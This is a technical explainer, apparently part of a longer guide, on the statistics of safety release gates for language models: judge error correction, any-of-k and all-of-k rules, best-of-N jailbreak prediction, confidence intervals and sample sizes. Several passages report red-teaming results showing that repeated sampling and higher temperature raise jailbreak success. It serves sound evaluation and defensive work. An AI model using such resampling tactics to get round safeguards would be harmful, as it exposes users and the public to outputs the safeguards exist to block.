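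False positives also add up over repeated generations. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 39.5% of prompts at least once in 50 attempts, even if every response were safe. This assumes that the errors are independent, but a judge that wrongly flags one refusal may well flag similar ones.

### Keeping the judge constant

Running the judge at temperature 0 removes most of the label noise at no extra cost. Some noise may remain because rounding can affect the judge as it affects the model under test.

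Running the judge at temperature 0 can also turn noise into bias. A judge that labels a borderline response unsafe 40% of the time at temperature 1.0 may label it safe every time at temperature 0.

A team can avoid surprise updates by pinning the judge, which means using one fixed model version with the same prompt and settings. This works until the provider withdraws the version. Even a pinned judge can become less accurate when the responses it grades change. Dobi and colleagues list model updates, new kinds of content and policy changes as reasons to keep checking a judge against human decisions.

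When the judge has to change, the team can run the new one on stored responses from the baseline version. In the example above, both versions would have a measured rate of 6.7% under the judge with 95% specificity, and the apparent regression would disappear. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the responses along with the judge's version, instructions and settings, and revalidating the judge whenever its model changes. Rejudging requires only computing time, but it removes the bias from the comparison only if the judge makes errors equally often on both versions.

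People can also check the flagged responses before the team accepts a rise as real. When Pinterest's system raises an alert, it relabels the same items and sends the ones that most affect the estimate to experts. With 1,000 generations, the judge in the example would flag about 47 responses, 29 of them wrongly (own arithmetic). People could read all 47 and remove the false positives, but they would still miss the roughly two unsafe responses that the judge labelled safe. They would also have to check the baseline's flagged responses to keep the comparison fair.

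### Correcting the rate with human labels

If a team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the worked case, this gives (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The method assumes the judge is better than guessing, meaning it flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out.

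To estimate the two error rates, people label a calibration sample of responses that the judge has also labelled. They should label each response before seeing the judge's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the verdict, which could have biased the human labels towards it.

Small calibration samples can produce impossible corrected rates. The same study estimated specificity for one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero. Even GPT-5.4's specificity in the peer-review task was estimated from 94 examples with three errors, so its false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9% (own arithmetic). That range is too wide for correcting a measured rate of 4.7%.

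Lee and colleagues show that using human labels directly on the responses under test is sometimes better than using them to calibrate the judge. In the worked case, a team would need about 3,000 direct human labels to estimate a true rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, but about 6,000 calibration labels to reach the same precision through the judge, even if the judge labelled an unlimited number of responses (own arithmetic). Calibration would need fewer labels overall only if the team could reuse the calibration sample for later versions.

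The correction also can't recover failures when the judge flags nothing, and a gate that used such a judge would pass every version. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that carry out transactions, concludes that without independent human data, a measured failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions that a release gate compares, the floor created by false positives cancels out. The difference in measured failure rates then equals the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. For the judge in the example, J is 0.87, so a true rise of 2 points appears as a rise of 1.74 points. The team can see the direction of the change without correcting either rate.

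A comparison between two models can be badly wrong if the judge's error rates differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of two judges put it 11.5 and 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same calibration sample increased the error, putting Gemma 21.8 and 33.0 points behind.

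Both judges assessed Gemma's answers very poorly, with a J below 0.2, and Qwen's much better. Successive versions of one product should usually be more alike than Gemma and Qwen, and a good safety judge should have a much higher J. But a fine-tune that replaces short refusals with long, cautious answers could still change the judge's error rate. If specificity fell from 97% to 96% on the new answers, the measured failure rate would rise by about one point with no change in safety (own arithmetic).

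Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference before reusing a calibration sample. The comparison can still be unfair when the difference is small. In his results on mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and J did not clearly differ between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind.

The alternative is for people to label a new sample from each version, which is the work that an automatic judge was supposed to avoid. One such method, PPI++, starts with the human-labeled failure rate in the sample and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's failure rates on the full set and on the sample. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen correction. In his own biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma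 ahead but made its lead almost three times too large.

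## What to count when each prompt is run several times

When a gate sends each prompt ten times, the judge returns ten labels per prompt, and the gate needs a rule for combining them into a result. The choice of rule matters because two reasonable rules can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Four rules for combining generations

Suppose a gate generates k independent responses to a prompt, each unsafe with probability p. The gate can take the mean failure rate, which is the share of responses that are unsafe. Or it can give the prompt a single verdict, failing it if any response is unsafe, if more than half are, or only if all are. The table gives each rule's expected result for a prompt with p = 5% (own arithmetic).

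| Rule | Formula | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | p | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Any of k | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% |
| More than half of k | Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ | 5% | 0.7% | 0.0003% |
| All of k | pᵏ | 5% | 0.0125% | about 10⁻¹¹% |

In the majority formula, C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j responses out of k, and the sum runs over every j greater than k/2.

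The rules all give the same result when a prompt is run once. With ten generations, the same prompt fails 40% of the time under the any-of-k rule and almost never under the majority and all-of-k rules. Only the mean has the same expected value for every k, and extra generations make it more precise.

The word "all" can cause confusion because its effect depends on whether a rule counts successes or failures. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents, reports the mean attack success rate and a reliability measure called pass^k, the probability that all k trials of a task succeed. This measure gets stricter as k rises. If success means that the agent stayed safe, then under a rule requiring k successes, one unsafe trial is enough to fail the agent. A rule that fails the agent only when all k trials are unsafe gets more lenient as k rises.

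*The Great Pretender* uses the lenient all-of-k rule and argues that a single attempt inflates success rates by counting lucky hits. That can happen when researchers keep only the prompts that worked once and include that same success in the reported rate. In a fixed suite, though, lucky hits and misses cancel out on average, so one attempt per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the mean success rate. The all-of-k rule instead estimates the average of pᵏ, where p is a prompt's chance of success on one attempt.

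A majority vote makes sense when one response is judged several times, because that response is either unsafe or not, but ten different responses have no single correct label. If a new version gives unsafe responses to each prompt 20% of the time, up from 2%, a majority vote over ten responses flags each prompt only 0.6% of the time (our calculation), so the gate would probably miss a tenfold increase in the failure rate.

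### Two models with the same mean

Model A fails each of 100 prompts 5% of the time. Model B always fails five of the prompts and never fails the other 95. Both have a mean failure rate of 5%.

With ten generations per prompt, A fails about 40 prompts under the any-of-10 rule and B fails five, so A looks eight times as bad. Under the majority and all-of-10 rules, B still fails five prompts and A almost certainly fails none, so B looks far worse (own arithmetic). Both rankings are correct, because A will eventually give an unsafe answer to any request if someone keeps repeating it, while B always answers the same five requests unsafely and never the other 95.

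A team that knows only the mean can't work out the any-of-10 rate. Putting 5% into the formula gives 40%, which is right for A but eight times the true rate for B. Nguyen and colleagues make the general point that averaging the prompts' failure rates and then applying the formula usually gives a different answer from applying the formula to each prompt and then averaging.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

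Real suites lie between A and B. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models per-prompt failure rates with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β). If both parameters are large, nearly every prompt has a rate close to the mean, as in model A. If both are close to zero, nearly every rate is close to 0 or 1, as in model B.

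A prompt drawn from this distribution fails at least once in N attempts with probability

1 − Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The table applies the formula to two beta distributions and compares them with A and B. All four suites have a mean of 5% (own arithmetic).

| Spread of failure rates | Any of 1 | Any of 10 | Any of 100 |
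|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: every prompt at 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 19 | 5% | 34.5% | 84.0% |
| Beta, α = 0.1, β = 1.9 | 5% | 18.5% | 34.5% |
| Model B: five prompts at 100%, the rest at 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For large N, the share of prompts that have not failed after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). A small α means that many prompts have failure rates very close to zero, so few of them fail even with extra attempts.

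Feng and colleagues send each prompt n times and find the α and β that make the observed failure counts most likely. To predict the share of prompts that would have no failure in N attempts, they multiply the share that had none in n attempts by (n / N)^α. Suppose 25% of prompts have no failure in 100 attempts and α is 0.37, the value they fitted for one attack on GPT-4.1-mini. About 10.7% should then have no failure in 1,000 attempts, so about 89% should fail at least once (own arithmetic).

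The simpler method treats each prompt's observed failure rate as its true rate. A prompt that fails 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 100 attempts, in which case the method predicts that it will never fail. But the prompt has a 99% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts (own arithmetic).

Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true any-of-1,000 rates, then predicted those rates from random samples of 100 attempts. Across the 12 combinations, the beta method was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The beta method's largest error was about six points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

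Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, a tendency the researchers acknowledge. In a safety gate, predicting too low is worse than predicting too high. The beta curve also passed a goodness-of-fit test in only nine of the 12 combinations, and it implies that every prompt eventually fails, which is false for a suite like model B's. For such suites, Feng and colleagues give an extension that assumes a fixed share of prompts never fails. They didn't test the most expensive frontier models, so the method's accuracy on those models is unknown.

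Their data also include a real case like that of models A and B. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, an attack called ADV-LLM succeeded on about 27% of first attempts, while random changes to letters and capitalization succeeded on about 15% (calculated here from the fitted parameters). By 15 attempts, the random changes were ahead. After 1,000, they had worked on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

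### Repeated sampling changes the quantity being estimated

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons are flawed because they compare an any-of-k rate with a single-attempt rate. Both are called "attack success rate", but they estimate different properties of the model. The researchers liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a mismatch that a larger trial wouldn't fix.

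A study by Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for an attack that varies the sampling settings and 31% for GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt. The study generated 392 responses per prompt for the settings attack and kept the most promising one, but generated only one response per prompt for GCG. A prompt that produces a harmful response only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts, so the gap is weak evidence of which attack is better.

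An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues separates the two effects. They sent each of 100 prompts to Llama 2 13B Chat 49 times at each of 49 temperature settings. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature because more prompts had a small chance of success, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

They also sent 160 unaltered prompts from another team's benchmark to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response succeeded. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original benchmark had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges differed, but it shows that repetition alone can rival sophisticated attacks on this measure. Few products run at temperature 2.0, and many of the prompts weren't harmful (one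 asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so 83% isn't a credible estimate of how often the model can be made to cause harm.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a more ordinary temperature. They sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B in their original wording, 100 times each, at temperature 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% under the check for refusal phrases, 80% under the trained classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B with a written rubric. The 100% means only that every request got at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase, and some of those answers were incoherent. Manual inspection using informal criteria put the rate at about 42%.

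Even the 50% figure is easy to misread as a failure rate. It could come from as few as 25 unsafe responses among 5,000, a mean of 0.5% (own arithmetic). The judge's false positives could also inflate it, because they add up over repeated generations. At an independent rate of 0.7% per response, they alone would flag about half of the prompts within 100 attempts (own arithmetic). The manual inspection makes it unlikely that false positives explain the whole result. But nobody has validated this judge on these responses, and the researchers say their records don't fully specify which responses each judge received.

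### Changing k, and rerunning until a pass

An any-of-k gate becomes stricter as k increases. If every prompt in the running example fails 2% of the time, the any-of-5 rate is 9.6% and the any-of-10 rate is 18.3% (own arithmetic). A team that measured its baseline with five generations and tests the new version with ten will see the rate almost double even if the model hasn't changed. The old baseline is then no longer valid, and widening the tolerance band is not a sensible fix.

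The first gate in the running example blocks a release if any of its 50 responses is unsafe. Sending each prompt ten times applies the same rule to 500 responses, which makes the gate useless because it would block the unchanged model in more than 99.99% of runs (own arithmetic).

A team that has stored the number of failures for each prompt can often rescue its baseline. If a prompt failed c times in n generations, the any-of-k rate for any k up to n is

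1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the prompts. One failure in ten generations gives an any-of-5 rate of 50%. The matching formula for all-of-k, which *DUMA-Bench* uses for its successes, is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Neither formula works for a k larger than n. A baseline of ten generations can be restated at five but not at 20, unless the team accepts the errors of a method like the beta model.

A large k also makes the any-of-k rate less sensitive to regressions. If the failure rate of every prompt doubles from 2% to 4%, the any-of-10 rate rises from 18% to 34%, but the any-of-100 rate rises only from 87% to 98% (own arithmetic). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends fixing the number of attempts before testing, so that nobody can pick a favourable number afterwards. It also points out that near-identical repeats, independent variations and attacks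 that adapt to earlier answers can each produce a different curve.

By contrast, rerunning a test until it passes makes it more lenient with each extra try, because it blocks the release only if every try fails (an all-of-k rule). A test that fails half the time passes at least once in three tries with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. For the original gate, allowing up to three tries cuts false alarms from 64% to 26%, which explains the appeal. But if the failure rate doubles to 4%, the gate misses the regression 34% of the time instead of 13%. With ten tries, it misses the regression 75% of the time (own arithmetic).

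Rerunning individual prompts has a similar bias. If each prompt gets three tries to pass, model A would almost always pass all 100 prompts and model B would still fail five (own arithmetic). The gate would catch only failures that happen nearly every time. A team that wants a second run can add the new responses to the old ones instead of replacing them, but deciding to continue after seeing a bad result introduces other errors.

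### Persistent attackers and ordinary traffic

Most ordinary users send a request once, so the mean failure rate is the right measure for them. Multiplying it by the number of requests gives the expected number of unsafe responses, whether the failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses the failure probability per generation for this purpose. It warns that shared server conditions could make the generations correlated, in which case the uncertainty estimates would be too optimistic.

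That forecast holds only if the suite resembles real traffic, and suites of harmful prompts seldom do. Chouldechova and colleagues note that developers of jailbreak datasets may choose prompts by fairly arbitrary heuristics. The mean can still show whether one version is worse than another on the same suite, but it doesn't predict the number of incidents after release.

The any-of-k rate is suited to measuring the risk from an attacker who keeps asking for one answer, because a single failure is enough. The best k is roughly the number of attempts the product allows before it blocks or slows the user. Feng and colleagues also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of requests. Using 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations of attack, model and judge. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

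An attacker who will accept any harmful answer can switch requests instead of repeating one. Feng and colleagues show that if each attempt uses a randomly chosen request, the chance of at least one success depends only on the mean failure rate. Ten such attempts succeed at least once about 40% of the time against both A and B (own arithmetic). Against B, however, a success gives the attacker a prompt that works every time and can be shared with others. An all-of-k count is worth tracking because it measures this danger, but that is no reason to excuse prompts that fail only sometimes.

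A gate can therefore use the mean as its main condition and add an any-of-k limit where repeated attacks are a realistic threat. Both can be computed from the same stored labels, and *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting them together.

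## How many generations a gate needs

A gate estimates a model's true failure rate, and the estimate's accuracy depends mainly on the number of generations. A team can usually catch a rise from 2% to 10% with about a hundred generations per version, but needs about 3,000 to catch a rise from 2% to 3%.

### The margin of error on a failure rate

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent generations, the measured failure rate has a standard error of

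SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured failure rate and the true one. In the running example, one generation per prompt gives n = 50 and a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, which is as large as the failure rate. Ten generations per prompt reduce it to 0.63 points, and a hundred to 0.20 (own arithmetic). Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many generations.

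The team doesn't know p, so the usual 95% confidence interval uses the measured rate p̂ in its place and runs from p̂ − 1.96 SE to p̂ + 1.96 SE. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped normal curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the interval for language-model benchmarks, which often have thousands of questions.

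This normal interval is unreliable when generations are few and failures are rare. If none of the 50 responses is unsafe, p̂ and the standard error are both 0, so the interval contains only 0. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 data points, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

That is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Safety gates usually deal with rates near 0%, where the problem is much worse. At a true rate of 2% with 50 generations, the normal interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time, mainly because 36% of runs have no failures (own arithmetic).

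Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The extra terms pull the estimate slightly towards one half and keep the interval from collapsing at zero. One failure in 50 generations gives an interval from 0.4% to 10.5%, and ten failures in 500 give 1.1% to 3.6%. The Wilson interval isn't perfect either. In the case where the normal interval succeeds 64% of the time, it succeeds about 92% of the time (own arithmetic).

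### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Each attempt here corresponds to a generation, and each completed attack to an unsafe response. For 3 completed attacks in 10 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval is about 11% to 60% (own arithmetic), so the model's true success rate could plausibly be as low as one in nine or higher than one half.

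In May 2026 the institute tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The success rate appeared to have doubled, but the new interval, 31% to 83%, overlaps heavily with the old one (own arithmetic).

Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test starts from the total, here nine successes in 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to distribute those successes among the attempts, and 62,120 leave either checkpoint with three or fewer. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (p = 0.37, own arithmetic).

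A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a simple Bayesian method that starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. It gives a probability of about 90% that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate (own arithmetic). A team that needed to know whether the model improved would have reason to run more attempts. About 31 per checkpoint would usually be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 60% (own arithmetic, using the sample-size formula below).

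Press reports made finer comparisons than this. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared 2 successes in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 3 in 10 for Mythos, a difference of one attempt. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* included later results in which GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10, one more than before.

Ten attempts can be enough to show that a model can complete the attack, because a single success proves it. No earlier model had completed it. A safety team may therefore need far fewer generations to learn whether a dangerous answer is possible than to learn whether it has become more common.

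### When no generation fails

A suite with no failures gives no proof that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of n safe responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives a simple approximation to this limit, known as the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. The table compares this approximation with the exact limit (own arithmetic).

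| Generations without a failure | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

A clean run of the 50-prompt suite is therefore compatible with a failure rate almost three times the 2% baseline. Ruling out a rate above 2% takes 149 clean generations, but the accepted model would produce 149 in a row only about 5% of the time (own arithmetic).

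The limit also depends on whether it applies to the whole suite or to a single prompt. If 50 prompts each get ten safe responses, the limit is 0.6% for the suite's mean failure rate but 26% for any single prompt. A prompt that fails one time in five would still have about an 11% chance of getting ten safe responses (own arithmetic).

The limit on the mean failure rate still holds when some prompts fail more often than others. For a given mean, concentrating the failures in a few prompts makes a clean run less likely, so the true limit can only be lower. But if the judge misses 10% of unsafe responses, the limit after 100 clean generations rises from 3.0% to 3.3% (own arithmetic).

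### Comparing two versions

A release gate compares a new version with a baseline, and both measurements contain sampling error. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing AI agents, gives a standard formula for the number of trials that each version needs:

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the baseline failure rate, p₂ is the higher rate the team wants to detect, α is the false alarm rate, and β is the rate of missed regressions when the true rate is p₂. The z values come from the normal curve. For 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection (80% power), they are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18.

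The table applies the formula to the running example (own arithmetic).

| Rise in failure rate | Generations per version | Per prompt, with 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 106 | 3 |
| 2% to 5% | about 460 | 10 |
| 2% to 4% | about 900 | 18 |
| 2% to 3% | about 3,000 | 61 |

The difference in failure rates is squared in the denominator, so small regressions take many more generations to detect. A rise of one point needs more than six times as many as a rise of three points. Detecting the same proportional increase also takes more generations when the failure rate is lower. For small p, detecting a doubling takes roughly 18.5/p generations per version, so a model that fails 0.1% of the time would need about 18,500 (own arithmetic).

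A team can save generations by reusing its baseline. If it has measured the accepted version enough times to make the remaining error negligible, it needs only about 190 generations from the new version to detect a rise to 5%, or 1,400 to detect a rise to 3% (own arithmetic). But any error in the stored baseline biases every later comparison in the same direction.

The formula also assumes that the gate blocks a release whenever the difference is statistically significant. But Bhardwaj's own rule requires the measured difference to be at least as large as the regression the team wants to detect, as well as significant. When the true difference is exactly that large, about half of all measurements fall below it, so the gate would catch the regression only about half the time, however many generations the team runs. Bhardwaj nevertheless states that the formula guarantees the chosen power.

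### Where the normal approximation fails

The sample-size formula relies on the normal curve, which describes small counts badly. With 106 generations, a model that fails 2% of the time produces about two failures on average. The count can only be a whole number, so its steps are large relative to that average, and most results fall close to zero.

Fisher's exact test is a natural replacement because it doesn't need the approximation, but Bowyer and colleagues describe it as too conservative for small samples. For the first row of the table, with 106 generations per version and a one-sided test at the 5% level, Fisher's test raises false alarms only about 0.9% of the time. It detects the rise from 2% to 10% about 72% of the time, instead of 80% (own arithmetic), so 106 is a minimum for a team that uses this test. For the rise from 2% to 3%, each version produces dozens of failures and the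 approximation is much better.

For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues prefer their Bayesian method. A few lines of code compute the probability that the new version is worse, using only the number of failures and generations for each version. Their tests drew the true failure rates from the distribution that the method assumes, which favors it. When they repeated the tests with other distributions, the method generally did no worse than the normal interval, but a team whose models almost always refuse should still check how it behaves at failure rates near zero.

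The cost of these generations varies greatly, and for one-turn prompts it can be trivial. Broadwater estimates in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that 50 judged generations for each of 225 prompts cost about $0.95 per model at the prices he used. That is 11,250 generations, more than three times the number needed to detect a rise in failure rate from 2% to 3% (own arithmetic).

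Agents that use tools over many steps can cost far more. Bhardwaj assumes $5 to $15 per run for complex agents on frontier models, so 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. His own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, which works out to about three cents each. Pricing a few of its own runs first would help a team decide what size of regression it can afford to look for.

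### More prompts or more generations per prompt

A team can use 500 generations to run 500 prompts once each or 50 prompts ten times each. The better choice depends on whether the team wants to measure the failure rate on particular prompts or on harmful requests in general.

Suppose the suite is fixed, with m prompts and k generations per prompt, and prompt i fails with probability pᵢ. From one run to the next, the measured mean has a variance (the square of the standard error) of

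Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (m²k)

This variance never exceeds the simple binomial formula's p̄(1 − p̄)/(mk), where p̄ is the mean failure rate. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) equals p̄(1 − p̄) minus the variance of the prompts' failure rates, so differences between prompts make the result more repeatable. With 50 prompts and ten generations each, the standard error is 0.63 points if every prompt fails 2% of the time, and 0.60 points if ten prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail. It is zero if one prompt always fails and the other 49 never do, because every run then gives exactly 2% (own arithmetic).

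When a gate sends the same uneven suite to both versions, the sample sizes above are therefore slightly larger than necessary, which is a safe error. For a given mix of failure rates, only the total number of generations matters, so 100 prompts with five generations each work as well as 50 prompts with ten each.

Conclusions about new prompts are another matter. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population, and his analysis adds a second source of error, the luck of which prompts ended up in the suite:

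variance = (variance of pᵢ between prompts) / m + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (mk)

More generations per prompt shrink only the second term. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for three ways to allocate 500 generations. The mean failure rate is 2% in both populations of prompts (own arithmetic).

| Prompts × generations | A fifth of prompts fail 10% of the time | One prompt in 50 always fails |
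|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 50 × 10 | 0.82 | 1.98 |
| 10 × 50 | 1.40 | 4.43 |

For a fixed number of generations, using more prompts is always at least as good for this purpose as repeating the same ones. If a few prompts account for all the failures, repetition adds nothing, because the second generation from each prompt only repeats the first result. But good adversarial prompts take work to write, and another generation usually takes little compute, so a team may reasonably repeat the prompts it already has. The team also needs repetition to measure an individual prompt's failure rate or an any-of-k rate.

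How soon repetition stops helping depends on the prompts. In Miller's example, where the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, going from one answer per question to two cuts the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Repetition helps more when failures are rare and spread over many prompts. In the table's first population, going from one generation to ten on 50 prompts cuts the variance by 83% (own arithmetic).

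Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation between answers to the same question. In his true-or-false example, greedy decoding removes this variation but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. When the first token determines the answer, he suggests reading the token probabilities directly instead of sampling. This method doesn't work for most safety tests, because a refusal rarely depends on one token alone.

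Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question when both have answered the same questions. If both tend to do worse on the same questions, the differences in difficulty largely cancel out of the comparison. Successive versions of one product should have more in common than unrelated models, which is a good reason to keep the gate's suite fixed between releases. A fixed suite still can't detect a regression on requests it doesn't contain.

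### Prompts that share a source

Many adversarial suites contain several variants of the same jailbreak. If one variant works, the others probably do too, so the suite gives less information about new attacks than its size suggests. Miller addresses this with a clustered standard error, which accounts for related questions. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, it was about three times the ordinary standard error.

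Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing 100 math problems from a large pool and scoring the same small model on each draw. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the draw had ten variants of each of ten templates.

A classical formula from survey research, the design effect, gives the factor by which the variance grows:

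design effect = 1 + (V − 1)ρ

V is the number of variants per source, and ρ measures how similar results are within a source, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. ρ was about 0.74 for the math templates, while its median was 0.034 for coding tasks from the same software repository.

If a team writes five variants of each of ten jailbreaks, the 50 prompts give about as much information as 13 unrelated prompts when ρ is 0.74, and about as much as 44 when ρ is 0.034 (own arithmetic). Qiu didn't test safety prompts, and jailbreak variants could behave like either group. A team can estimate ρ from its own stored results, as Qiu did for coding. In that work, data from ten earlier systems predicted the growth in the standard deviation for a typical new system to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories.

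This correction worked well for average scores. For an any-of-16 score, however, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time when the problems came from ten templates, so it may not work for a gate with an any-of-k condition.

### What breaks independence

All the formulas for repeated generations assume that one response to a prompt does not influence the next. Broadwater warns that shared server conditions and rate limits can break this assumption.

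Caching is the simplest way to lose independence. Some software stores the response to a request and returns it when the same request arrives again. If this happens during a gate run, ten generations per prompt are one generation and nine copies. The standard error for the 50-prompt suite would be 2.0 points, but the team would calculate 0.63 by counting the copies as independent (own arithmetic). Prompt caching, which stores the model's processing of the prompt, is harmless because the model still samples a new response each time. Long identical responses at a high temperature are a warning sign of response caching, though short refusals can match by chance.

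The judge's errors can also be correlated across generations. If it wrongly labels one stock refusal as unsafe, and the model gives that refusal every time to one of the 50 prompts, the measured failure rate rises by two percentage points on every run (own arithmetic). The results would look repeatable, which could make the team more confident in a wrong number.

Changes by the provider are harder to spot. If a company updates a hosted model during a run, the measured failure rate averages the rates of two models. If the update comes after the baseline run and before the test of a new system prompt, the team may blame the prompt for a change caused by the update. Teams can reduce this risk by testing the baseline and the new version during the same hours, mixing their requests in random order, and recording the model version with each response.

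Even weak correlation substantially increases the variance when k is large. The design effect formula also applies to generations from one prompt, with V replaced by k. If the errors in ten generations have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large, and 500 generations give about as much information as 263 independent ones (own arithmetic). Running the whole suite several times on different days is a useful check. If the results vary more than the formula predicts, the generations were not independent or the system changed.

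### Three, ten or fifty per prompt

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and at least ten for deployment decisions. His criterion was again agreement with the majority label, this time among all 20 responses to a prompt. A majority label is much easier to estimate than a failure rate.

If a prompt fails 2% of the time, its majority label is "safe", and a single generation matches that label 98% of the time. But estimating the prompt's failure rate to within one percentage point would take about 750 generations (own arithmetic).

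A rule about generations per prompt also leaves out the number of prompts. Three generations for each of Larsen's 876 prompts make 2,628, nearly enough to detect a rise in the mean failure rate from 2% to 3%. Three per prompt in the 50-prompt suite make only 150, and the smallest rise the gate would catch 80% of the time is from 2% to about 8%. With ten per prompt, that rise is from 2% to 4.8% (own arithmetic).

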